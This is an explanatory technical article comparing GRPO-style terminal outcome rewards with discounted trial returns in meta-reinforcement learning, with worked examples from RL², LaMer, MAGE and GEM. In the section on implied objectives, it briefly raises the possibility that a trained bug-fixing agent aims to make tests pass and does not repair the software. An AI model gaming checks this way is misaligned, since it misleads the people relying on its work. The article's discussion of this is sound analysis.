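# Terminal outcome rewards and group-relative advantages compared with discounted returns in meta-reinforcement learning

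## The two training schemes and their vocabulary

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, using numerical rewards for its actions instead of examples of correct answers. Companies that build large language models use it to train these models to work on a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), an older research field, uses reinforcement learning to produce networks that can themselves learn. Such a network improves at an unfamiliar task over a few attempts without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

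Language-model agents and classic meta-RL agents both have to gather information as they act, but their training scores them differently. A language-model agent commonly receives a single reward at the end of an attempt, and the training procedure compares that reward with those from other attempts at the same task. Classic meta-RL summed rewards over a whole series of attempts and gave later rewards less weight. The scoring method affects how much an agent gains by exploring before it commits to an approach, and how late a consequence can occur and still count toward the agent's score.

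### One agent and one bug

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Tencent on tasks such as searching hundreds of saved versions of a software project for a bug, patching it, and proving that the patch works. One task may take more than 300 turns, where a turn is roughly one command from the model and one reply from the computer.

At each turn the model receives a history of the instruction, its own earlier output and the computer's replies. The *policy* is the rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and an action can be a single token (a word or piece of a word) or a whole command. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final state, including all turns and tool calls. When the rollout ends, a checking program runs tests on the repaired project and outputs a number, the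 *reward*. If the rollout has no other reward, this is a *terminal outcome reward*, for example 1 if the bug is gone and 0 if it is not.

The *return* of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it. The trainer can count every later reward in full, or multiply it by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after an action adds about 0.35 to that action's return, whereas with γ = 1 it adds 1 regardless of the delay. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use a racing game to show why a trainer would discount. If the only reward is 1 for crossing the finishing line, a fast lap and a slow one have the same undiscounted return, but a discount factor below 1 gives the fast lap a higher return.

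The return then has to become a change of weights. Policy-gradient methods make each action that the agent took more or less probable, in proportion to how well things went afterwards:

change in θ ∝ Σₜ (Rₜ − b) · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

In this formula, θ stands for the weights, hₜ for the history at step t, aₜ for the action, Rₜ for the return that followed and π for the policy. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make aₜ more likely given hₜ.

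The remaining term, b, is the *baseline*, which the trainer subtracts from the return to reduce noise in the update. The difference, Rₜ − b, is the *advantage*. If the agent fixes a quarter of such bugs and the baseline is 0.25, a success has an advantage of +0.75 and a failure has one of −0.25, so failures also affect the update. The baseline may come from a *critic*, a network that learns to predict the return from the history so far. As long as the baseline does not depend on the action being judged, it changes how noisy the update is but not its average direction.

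### Learning to learn in classic meta-RL

Policy-gradient training is slow. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the best Atari-playing programs of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of uninterrupted play to master one game, while the human player needed two hours. They attributed the gap to the programs' lack of prior knowledge and proposed training the learning process itself.

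In their maze experiment, for example, the trainer draws a maze at random and puts the agent in it, with a target hidden somewhere. After the agent makes one attempt to find the target, the environment resets and the agent tries again in the same maze, with the target in the same place. Each attempt, ending at a reset, is an *episode*. The series of episodes on one unknown task is a *trial*, and the next trial uses a new maze.

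The agent is a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory (its hidden state) that it updates at every step. Its inputs are the current observation, its last action, the last reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The memory carries over between episodes within a trial and resets at the start of each new trial.

Learning therefore happens at two speeds. In the survey literature, for example Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, these are the inner and the outer loop. Within a trial only the memory changes, and that is the inner loop: the agent finds out where this target is. Across many trials an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the weights, so that the network gets better at finding out. That slow process is the *outer loop*. Duan and colleagues used a policy-gradient method for it, with a recurrent critic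 as the baseline (in the maze experiment the critic and the policy shared one network), and had it maximise the expected discounted reward of the whole trial:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E stands for the average over random tasks and random actions. The sum continues across resets to the last step of the last episode, with γ set to 0.99, so higher rewards in the second episode can make up for rewards lost while searching in the first.

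In small mazes, the agent's successful first episodes took 52.4 steps on average and its successful second episodes took 39.1, with no weight update in between. However, the agent sometimes forgot where the target had been and searched for it again.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, did much the same at DeepMind in the same year. In one task, they trained a network on 20,000 two-armed slot machines with unknown payout probabilities, giving it 100 pulls on each, then froze the weights and tested it on 300 new machines. It lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed strategies, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal strategy here. These results average the best five of 100 training runs, so they show the method's best performance rather than its typical performance. In a control experiment, performance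 fell to chance when the last reward was removed from the network's input, so the frozen network had been using its rewards to identify the better arm.

(Readers who go to the original should know that Wang and colleagues use the words differently. Their "episode" is a trial in the sense used here, and their "trial" is a single pull.)

In another branch of meta-RL, the inner loop changes the weights. Beck and colleagues give the example of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which learns starting weights from which a few gradient steps are enough for a new task. The memory-based branch is the relevant one for language models, because they also normally work with fixed weights.

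### One GRPO training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to reduce the computing resources needed for training. The usual method at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a critic, which is typically about as large as the model being trained and is hard to train well when only the last token of an answer receives a reward. GRPO drops the critic and uses the model's other attempts at the same question as the baseline.

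For the bug-fixing agent, one step goes like this:

1. The current model attempts the same bug several times, each time from the same prompt. These rollouts are a *group*, and each is a *sibling* of the others.
2. The checking program gives each rollout its reward.
3. The trainer computes one advantage per rollout from the rewards in the group.
4. Every token that the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, and a policy-gradient update changes the weights.

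The *group-relative advantage* of rollout i in a group of size G is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is its reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread.

Suppose the group has eight rollouts, two of which fix the bug. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. A successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a failed one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, as they always do. These figures use a divisor of eight for the standard deviation. With a divisor of seven, the other common convention, the standard deviation is 0.463 and the advantages shrink to about +1.62 and −0.54. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each task counts in training, because the standard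 deviation differs from task to task.

Two other parts of the formula limit the update. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range around its old value, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long.

The training method used for written algebra carries over almost unchanged to an agent's rollouts. *StraTA* (2026) describes the extension as assigning the reward of the whole rollout to every action in it. Text printed by the terminal stays in the history for the model to read, but it is left out of the update because the model did not write it.

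Giving every step in a rollout the same advantage doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. If one of the six failed rollouts found the defect within ten turns and then botched the patch, the steps that found the defect would still get −0.58, like all the others. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) and *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both criticize this loss of distinctions between steps. The method can still work because a useful step appears more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones, so its average advantage is positive over many groups, though this requires a lot of rollouts.

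In 2026, such agents are trained with PPO as well as GRPO. Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, calls GRPO the most common choice but notes a drift back to PPO for long tasks, and quotes the developers of GLM-5.2 on why they switched. When a history outgrows the context, the software condenses it, which splits one rollout into several training pieces. Siblings then have different numbers of pieces of very different lengths, which makes them awkward to compare. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for the same decision. Yang and colleagues run only one rollout per task, so there are no siblings and the critic is the only baseline. They still give the reward at the very end, but it is a score for the number of checks passed rather than a 1 or 0. Rewards at the end and comparisons with siblings are therefore often used together, but neither requires the other.

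### A rollout as a trial with one episode

A language model's weights do not change during a rollout, but its behaviour changes in response to what it reads. For example, the agent runs the tests, reads an error message that names a file it had not considered, and opens that file next. Its context, the text it can read, stores what it has learned about the bug, just as the maze agent's hidden state stored its knowledge of the target.

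Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state the parallel formally in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. The agent chooses each action based on the whole transcript so far, and an online reinforcement-learning algorithm is just a rule that maps histories to action probabilities. A model that adapts to a task this way, through memory or context and with fixed weights, is an *in-context learner*. On this view, ordinary GRPO training of a tool-using agent already has both loops of meta-RL. The outer loop is the training run over thousands of tasks, and the inner loop includes reading error messages.

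A rollout usually gives the agent only one attempt at the task. When the rollout ends, the checker runs, and then the training system discards the sandbox (the sealed-off computer in which the agent worked). In meta-RL terms, such a rollout is a trial with a single episode.

Eight sibling rollouts are eight separate attempts at one task. Each starts from the bare prompt in its own isolated copy of the environment, as Wolfe explains, so the eighth can't draw on the first seven the way a later episode in meta-RL can draw on earlier ones. The siblings' results are combined only in the weight update. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two schemes experimentally. Its ordinary training drew 24 independent rollouts per task, while its meta-RL version drew eight trials of up to three episodes each and kept the agent's memory of earlier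 episodes in context. Both therefore allowed at most 24 attempts per task.

The two schemes also differ in what the agent observes. The 2016 networks received each reward as an input, and Wang and colleagues' control experiment shows how much they depended on it. A terminal outcome reward arrives after the agent's last action, so within the rollout the agent has to learn from tool output instead, which is often quite informative in programming tasks.

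A language model is not necessarily good at adapting. Jiang and colleagues argue that agents trained in the ordinary way often settle into a fixed policy and adapt poorly at test time, and Lin and colleagues report that the frontier models of early 2026 were unreliable at learning from several attempts. Both teams therefore trained on trials of several episodes. *MAGE* (2026) also uses such trials, and computes the advantage from the reward of the final episode. Lin and colleagues counted successes over all three episodes without a discount, and used a form of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Jiang and colleagues applied a discount from one episode to the next. The components of the two schemes can evidently be recombined, so it makes sense to examine them one at a time.

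### Implied objective

The *implied objective* of a training rule is the quantity whose gradient the expected update follows, where the expectation is over all the rollouts that could have occurred. Comparing ingredients requires knowing this objective, and the trainer's stated intention is not always a good guide to it. For a plain policy gradient with undiscounted returns and a suitable baseline, the implied objective is the expected total reward. If the reward is 1 for a fixed bug and 0 otherwise, this is the probability of fixing the bug, averaged over the training tasks.

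Changing the update rule may change the objective it optimizes, or leave it without a single objective, because the rule assigns a direction to every possible setting of the weights and these directions need not all increase the same function. Clipping also complicates the analysis, which applies most cleanly to the first update after a batch of rollouts, when the new and old policies are still identical and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so all its updates fit this case.

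The objective implied by the training rule may differ from what the trained model pursues, if it pursues anything. Wang and colleagues stress a version of this point when they write that the learning procedure inside their network "can differ starkly" from the algorithm that trained it. Suppose training has raised the bug-fixing agent's success rate from 25 to 80 per cent. The resulting model might try to repair the software, or it might try to make tests pass, and the two could earn identical rewards on the training tasks. No calculation from the update rule can distinguish them. Similarly, a rule that counts rewards 300 turns ahead does not by itself show that the model plans 300 turns ahead.

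The two schemes differ in five ways that affect the implied objective or how an agent learns to pursue it. The right-hand column describes the plain form of GRPO, which many teams modify.

| | Classic meta-RL | GRPO for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of reward | At any step of any episode in the trial | Once, after the last action of the rollout |
| Discount | γ below 1 across the trial | None (γ = 1) |
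| Baseline | A critic's prediction from the history so far | The mean reward of the group |
| Normalization | No group, so no group spread to divide by | Division by the group's standard deviation |
| Shaping (extra reward for intermediate progress) | Common, for example a small cost per step in the maze | Absent in the plain form |

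## Discounted returns over a whole trial in classic meta-RL

Classic meta-RL maximizes J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where step numbering starts at the beginning of the trial and continues across episode resets. The return of an action at step t, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, therefore includes discounted rewards from later episodes in the trial.

Suppose a maze agent turns left in its first episode and finds the target. The return for that turn includes the reward for reaching the target in that episode and, at a lower weight, the reward for reaching it again in the second. If the trainer ended every return at the reset between episodes, the return would exclude the second reward, and training would give no credit to a search that only leads to a reward in the next episode.

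In the small mazes of Duan and colleagues, the agent took an average of 52 steps to find the target and 39 to find it again. At that pace, the two rewards arrive at about steps 52 and 91. With γ = 0.99, the rewards' weights at the start of the trial are 0.59 and 0.40, so the second success counts for about two-thirds as much as the first.

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Later rewards still count, since the first 100 steps hold only 63 per cent of the total weight and the weights shrink slowly after that.

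| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 500 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | 1 |

Each maze trial had two episodes of up to 250 steps, so a trial could last 500 steps. At the first step of a 500-step trial, a reward at the end has a weight of about 0.007.

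### Settings and scores in RL²

Duan and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in all their experiments, which covered the maze, bandits (slot machines with several arms of unknown payout) and random decision problems with ten states. In the maze, the agent received +1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall and −0.04 for every time step. The time-step penalty favours speed even without discounting, because an agent that wanders for a full 250-step episode loses 10 undiscounted points, ten times the reward for reaching the target.

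A second setting, λ, affects how the trainer estimates the advantage. Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) mixes observed rewards with the critic's predictions:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

Here V(h) is the critic's prediction of the return from history h, and δ measures how far one step's outcome differed from that prediction. In the maze experiment λ was 0.99, so prediction errors many steps later still contributed directly to an action's advantage. On the bandits λ was 0.3, so an error three pulls later had a weight of only 0.026. The critic then had to account for any longer-run benefit of a pull by predicting a higher return as soon as the pull had revealed something useful. λ makes no difference to the average advantage if the critic is perfect, but with an imperfect critic, a low λ can give informative pulls too little credit, even though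 γ is the same.

Training maximised a discounted sum of rewards, but Duan and colleagues scored agents by their undiscounted total reward over all pulls, averaged over 1,000 bandit problems. The two measures hardly differ for trials of 10 pulls. But if an agent receives the same reward on every pull of a 500-pull trial, the last 400 pulls contribute 80 per cent of the undiscounted total and only 36 per cent of the discounted sum (own calculation).

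RL² did well in short trials but fell behind in long ones. On bandit problems with 10 arms and 100 pulls, it scored 83.5, against 82.8 for the Gittins index. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it scored 438.9, against 463.7 for Gittins and 457.6 for UCB. On the random decision problems, RL² beat every hand-designed method in trials of 10 episodes (100 steps), but in trials of 100 episodes (1,000 steps) it scored 1,913.7, against 1,973.9 for the best of them.

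Suppose that after 50 of 500 pulls, an agent discovers an arm that gives 0.1 more reward per pull than its previous favourite. If the agent pulls the new arm from then on, the discovery adds 45 to the plain total over the remaining 450 pulls, but with γ = 0.99 it adds only about 9.8 to the discounted return measured from that moment (own calculation). Discounting therefore undervalues the discovery by a factor of more than four, and an agent with 50 arms to check has many such discoveries to make.

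Duan and colleagues trained the same network architecture to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it then performed as well as the index. They concluded that the outer loop needed a better reinforcement-learning algorithm. The result does show that the architecture wasn't the bottleneck. However, imitation replaced both the optimizer and the discounted objective, so the test can't show whether the shortfall came from a weak optimizer or a short-sighted objective. The shortfall is therefore not evidence for or against discounting. The Gittins index is the optimal solution to an infinite-horizon bandit problem with discounting, and it had the highest score here, so a discounted criterion does not rule out a high undiscounted total.

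### The factor that practical updates leave out

So far the calculations have taken the objective at face value. The updates that people actually run usually follow something slightly different. The exact gradient of the discounted objective (leaving out the baseline) is

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · Rₜ ]

and the usual update is

E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · Rₜ ]

The return Rₜ is discounted in both, but the second line lacks the factor γᵗ. The exact gradient includes this factor because J discounts rewards from the start of the trial, so any reward that an action at step 300 can influence is discounted by at least 300 steps. With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplies that action's contribution by about 0.05. The usual update omits it, so later actions are not down-weighted, and each action's return covers roughly one effective horizon starting at that action.

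Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, showed that several popular algorithms lacked this factor, although some of their inventors claimed an unbiased gradient. Without it, the update gives late states as much influence as early ones. Thomas argued that such algorithms suit a different objective, the average reward over an endless task, and proved the correspondence for a set of such tasks. He also derived versions with the factor restored, but called them impractical and recommended them only when the discounted reward must be maximised. One reason is clear in a 500-pull bandit, where the exact factor would shrink the contribution of the last pull to less than 1 per cent and waste most of the data.

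Does the usual update follow the gradient of some other objective, then? Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that it need not follow the gradient of any function at all. Their counterexample has two decisions. The agent first continues with probability p or stops with probability 1 − p. If it continues, it makes a second choice, which earns a reward of 1 with probability q. Separate weights control p and q. The expected discounted reward is γpq, because the reward arrives one step late, and its exact gradient has a factor γ in both directions:

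- exact gradient: γ·p′·q for the first weight and γ·p·q′ for the second
- usual update: γ·p′·q for the first weight and p·q′ for the second

Here p′ and q′ are the slopes of p and q with respect to their own weights. The usual update discounts the reward by one step for the first decision and not at all for the second, which comes immediately before the reward. For the update's two components to be the slopes of a single function, the first would have to change with the second weight at the same rate as the second changes with the first weight. These rates are γp′q′ and p′q′, which are equal only when γ = 1.

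Nota and Thomas give a second, worse example, in which the update leads to the lowest possible score. One weight controls the choice between actions A and B everywhere. At the first decision, A earns 1 and B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 now and gains 100 later, while B gains 2 now and loses 100 later. Always choosing A is best, for a total of 99. With γ = 0, the usual update counts only immediate rewards, and the second decision pushes the weight towards B twice as hard as the first pushes it towards A. Training therefore moves the agent towards always choosing B, for a total of −99. The exact gradient would ignore the second decision and lead to A. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that long tasks allow similar examples with γ = 0.99. The shared weight is also plausible, because a recurrent network uses the same weights in every episode of a trial.

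RL² was trained with a version of Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), one of eight popular algorithms whose implementations Nota and Thomas checked. None of the implementations included the factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers acknowledged the omission. If RL² followed the usual practice, the discount did not make training neglect late pulls, although the 36 per cent above would suggest that it did. It still made training undervalue discoveries whose rewards are spread over hundreds of pulls. In a revision of October 2026, Nota and Thomas limit the theorem to the plain update and say that it does not settle what TRPO or PPO optimizes. They also concede that methods without the factor work well in practice, and that the reason remains an open question.

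*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the *undiscounted* objective. In this interpretation, γ is a technical setting. Lowering it reduces noise, because distant, random rewards count for less in each return, but it introduces a systematic error about late consequences. This fits how Duan and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 and then reported undiscounted totals.

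### Experiments with no credit between episodes

A trainer can also use two discount factors, one applied at each step within an episode and one at each boundary between episodes. Setting the second to 0 removes all credit for rewards in later episodes, but the agent still keeps its memory from one episode to the next. Exploration should then disappear if it depends on that credit.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, ran this test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it to predict the value of each action and take the one with the highest prediction. The tasks were three-armed bandits and small gridworlds. In the gridworlds, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes and earned more for arriving sooner. Each task stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. Scores were scaled so that random play scored 0 and an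 agent with perfect knowledge scored 1.

With a between-episode discount of 0, the agent still explored on the bandits, without an appreciable loss of reward. In the gridworlds, the score was 0.408 with a discount of 0 and 0.670 with a nonzero one, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. Other changes lowered the score far more. It fell from 0.704 to 0.043 when the bandits changed after every episode on average, and to −0.052 with a memory of only 32 tokens.

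The bandit result is odd because predicting only the immediate reward does not explicitly encourage a model to try uncertain arms. Rentschler and Roberts propose an explanation they call *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. Real Thompson sampling draws one plausible payout for each arm, given the evidence so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Draws for an arm with little evidence vary widely, so that arm sometimes has the highest draw and gets tried. A network normally predicts the average payout, but a transformer's output also varies with irrelevant details of a long context, and they suggest that this variation works like a random draw. In a gridworld, the model would need good draws for whole sequences of actions, which is harder, and they think this is why credit from later episodes helps there.

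They describe the mechanism as empirical, without a theoretical basis, and the evidence for it is fairly thin. They show that choices vary a lot between repeated runs on the same bandit at first and less later. However, each run started with different random experience in its context, so a model that always picked the arm with the best record so far would show the same pattern.

Greedy play may also be enough to do well on bandit tasks. In Duan and colleagues' tests with five arms and 100 pulls, a purely greedy rule scored 74.8, compared with 49.9 for random play and 78.3 for Gittins. Greedy play probably isn't the full explanation, though, because Rentschler and Roberts' agent, with its usual discount of 0.9, scored 0.704 against 0.614 for actual Thompson sampling, and its score fell only a little when the discount was set to 0.

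The result is limited evidence about policy gradients because Rentschler and Roberts trained on a fixed dataset collected with random actions, in which every arm appears often. A policy-gradient agent trains on its own choices, so if it stops trying an arm, it gets no more data about that arm.

### LaMer and the price of a later success

Jiang and colleagues brought the two discounts to language-model agents. Their method, LaMer, gives Qwen3-4B, a small open model, up to three attempts at a task. After a failure the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the reflection and the earlier attempts stay in its context. A successful attempt earns 10 and a failed one earns 0. The return of an action is

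(discounted rewards in the rest of this attempt) + γ_traj · (return of the next attempt) + γ_traj² · (return of the one after)

where γ_traj is the between-episode discount, 0.6 by default. In RL², an early action in an episode is further from the next episode than a late one, and so receives less credit from it. Here both receive the same credit, however many turns lie between them and the next attempt.

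The main comparison is between LaMer and GiGPO, a method by Feng and colleagues. GiGPO compares sibling rollouts, as GRPO does, but also compares actions that siblings took in the same state. LaMer also used GiGPO as its optimizer. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | GiGPO, one attempt | LaMer, one attempt | GiGPO, three attempts | GiGPO with memory, three attempts | LaMer, three attempts |
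|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better over three, as one would expect of an agent that spends part of its first attempt gathering information. The column with memory is the fairer comparison because it lets the GiGPO model also read its earlier attempts and reflections. Giving GiGPO memory cut LaMer's lead from 12 to 8 points on Sokoban and from 19 to 14 on MineSweeper. On Webshop, memory slightly lowered GiGPO's score, so LaMer's lead grew from 14 to 15 points. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Sokoban and MineSweeper with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt.

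These success rates also show what γ_traj does to the objective. A LaMer trial stops at the first success, so a trial is worth 10 if the first attempt succeeds, 10·γ_traj if the second does and 10·γ_traj² if the third does. With the default of 0.6 that is 10, 6 or 3.6. For MineSweeper, the GiGPO model would average 5.4 on this scale and LaMer 6.0. If only the first attempt counted, GiGPO would win by 5.2 to 4.4. The two break even at a γ_traj of about 0.36 on MineSweeper and 0.33 on Webshop, and below that value the objective prefers the model that does better on its first attempt. (These are own calculations from the published success rates without memory, and they ignore any discount within an attempt.)

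With γ_traj = 1, a successful trial would be worth 10 no matter which attempt succeeded. The objective would be ten times the probability of at least one success in three attempts, which is the probability that the three-attempt columns measure. One might therefore expect values of γ_traj near 1 to give the best three-attempt scores.

Jiang and colleagues found otherwise when they varied γ_traj. Three-attempt results were best at about 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop, and at about 0.9 on MineSweeper. They interpret this as a balance between immediate and long-term rewards that differs from task to task. But the three-attempt score doesn't reward earlier success more, so a balance in the objective can't explain why a lower γ_traj improved it. More likely the lower value made learning easier, for example by keeping the noise of later attempts out of the credit for the first one. It is less clear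 why MineSweeper differs. Hidden information could be the reason, since knowing where the mines are helps in the next attempt, whereas a Sokoban board is fully visible from the start, but Webshop also hides information and still did best at 0.6.

LaMer's published gradient also leaves out the outer discount. The objective multiplies rewards in the third attempt by 0.36, but the update formula gives that attempt's actions full weight.

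### MAGE and the reward of the last episode

*MAGE* aims at the last of three episodes and, in its stated objective, gives the earlier ones no value of their own. It does this by rewarding improvement. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the ordinary rewards of the three episodes, the agent receives R₁ after the first, R₂ − R₁ after the second and R₃ − R₂ after the third. Without a discount, the sum is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

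Each earlier reward appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the last remains.

The return that *MAGE* prints for the actual update does not quite match. It follows LaMer's formula, except that it adds the full *returns* of later episodes where LaMer adds only their own rewards. Those returns already contain everything that comes after them, so the third episode enters the first episode's return twice. Without a discount, and ignoring small penalties (own calculation):

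- third episode: G₃ = R₃ − R₂
- second episode: G₂ = (R₂ − R₁) + G₃ = R₃ − R₁
- first episode: G₁ = R₁ + G₂ + G₃ = 2R₃ − R₂

Subtracting earlier rewards is harmless in the credit for the second and third episodes. R₁ is already fixed when the second episode begins, so subtracting it works like a baseline, and the same holds for R₂ in the third. But R₂ is not yet fixed during the first episode, so actions there would gain credit for a success in the third episode and lose credit for one in the second. It is hard to say whether the software follows the printed formula or the simpler one from LaMer, and the extra terms may be a notation error.

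The training runs also used a discount of 0.6 between episodes and 0.95 per step, so the cancellation is incomplete. Ignoring the per-step discount, the printed formula gives first-episode actions a return of 0.4R₁ − 0.12R₂ + 0.72R₃, while LaMer's version gives 0.4R₁ + 0.24R₂ + 0.36R₃. In both, success in the first episode still adds to the return, so "training on the last episode alone" describes the undiscounted objective better than it describes the actual runs.

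The agents did start slowly and improve. Over successive episodes, *MAGE*'s success rate rose from 40.6 to 77.3 per cent on Sokoban and from 66.4 to 100 per cent on Webshop. In the same experiments, LaMer scored only 70.3 per cent on Webshop, below GiGPO's 79.7, although Jiang and colleagues had found LaMer well ahead there. Both studies used Qwen3-4B as the base model, but *MAGE* let it reason at length before acting and Jiang and colleagues did not. *MAGE* also tested ordinary rewards in place of the differences, while keeping the credit between episodes. Success on Webshop then hardly rose from one episode to the next, but on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it reached 89.8 per cent, against 91.4 with the differences. The form of the reward evidently matters on some tasks. However, every run used a discount of 0.6, so the gain can't be attributed to a pure last-episode objective.

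## One undiscounted reward at the end of a rollout

People who train language-model agents usually don't discount the single reward at the end of a rollout, partly because of what they count as a step.

### Three ways to divide a rollout into actions

*GEM* (Liu, Sims et al., 2025), a paper on an open-source collection of training environments for language-model agents, describes three ways to define an action. An action can be a single token, a whole response (everything the model writes before the environment's next output), or the entire interaction from the prompt to the final state.

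The choice changes what γ does. Suppose a rollout contains 40 responses and 10,000 tokens, and γ is 0.99 (own calculation):

| Unit of action | Actions in the rollout | Weight of the final reward at the first action |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 10,000 | practically 0 |
| Response | 40 | 0.68 |
| Whole interaction | 1 | 1 |

If each token is an action and γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of only about 0.00004. An agent that found a bug in its first few turns would get almost no credit for it. Raising γ to about 0.99999 would preserve 90 per cent of the reward's weight across 10,000 tokens, but token count is a poor measure of elapsed time. A ten-token command can start a test run that takes an hour, while a thousand tokens of reasoning may take less than a minute. Liu and colleagues note that successful training with tokens as actions tends to use a single outcome reward and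 γ = 1.

When each action is a whole response, γ = 0.99 is a mild discount, but it becomes difficult to compare responses sampled from the same point. To judge the 20th response the way GRPO judges a rollout, the trainer would need several continuations from that exact point, and several more from every other turn, so the number of rollouts would grow very large. Liu and colleagues avoid this by comparing each response's return with the average return in the whole training batch.

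GRPO usually avoids the problem by treating the whole interaction as one action. The agent then makes a single decision and the reward follows at once, which leaves no delay for γ to act on. This convention also explains why every token gets the same credit. The probability of the whole interaction is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

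A · ∇ log π(rollout) = A · Σₜ ∇ log π(tokenₜ | history)

There is only one advantage A, so it multiplies every term.

Liu and colleagues regard both consequences as drawbacks. In their tests, GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn reasoning tasks but fell behind other methods on number guessing and Sudoku, where the environment gives rewards at individual turns. They attribute this to uniform credit. However, they generally used γ = 0.9 for games, while their GRPO formula adds up rewards without a discount, so the methods probably differed in discounting as well as in credit assignment.

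A trainer that treats the interaction as one action can still apply a discount by multiplying the final reward by γᵀ, where T is the number of steps, before comparing siblings. Every action then still gets the same credit, which is correct for the discounted objective when there is a single reward. The exact gradient weights an action at step t by γᵗ, and the return from that step is γᵀ⁻ᵗ times the reward, so their product is γᵀ times the reward at every step. Discounting each response's return separately, as Liu and colleagues do, gives late responses more credit than early ones because that update omits the factor γᵗ.

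### What a discount does to a single reward

If all rollouts have the same length, a discount multiplies every policy's expected return by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking.

If rollouts vary in length, discounting favours policies that finish early. Suppose one policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and takes 10 steps, while another succeeds 84 per cent of the time and takes 20. With γ = 0.99 the faster policy has the higher expected return (0.724 against 0.687), but with γ = 1 the slower one does (0.84 against 0.80). Their returns are equal at a γ of about 0.995 (own calculation).

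Liu and colleagues tested this preference with a guessing game. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, with the game answering "higher" or "lower" after each guess. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. Lower values of γ produced shorter games, and the number of turns approached 5.6, which Liu and colleagues give as the optimum. (That figure is log₂ 50. Perfect binary search actually needs 4.86 guesses on average and six at most, because a guess can be right before the range has shrunk to one number. This is an own calculation.)

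Liu and colleagues print one game for each of two discount factors. The agent trained with γ = 0.9 guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, and then 22, the only number left. The agent trained with γ = 0.999 repeated a guess it had already made and ran out of turns after ten. They explain that this agent had no incentive to finish early. With γ = 0.999, a success on the tenth guess is worth almost as much as one on the fifth (0.991 against 0.996), whereas with γ = 0.9 the values are 0.39 and 0.66.

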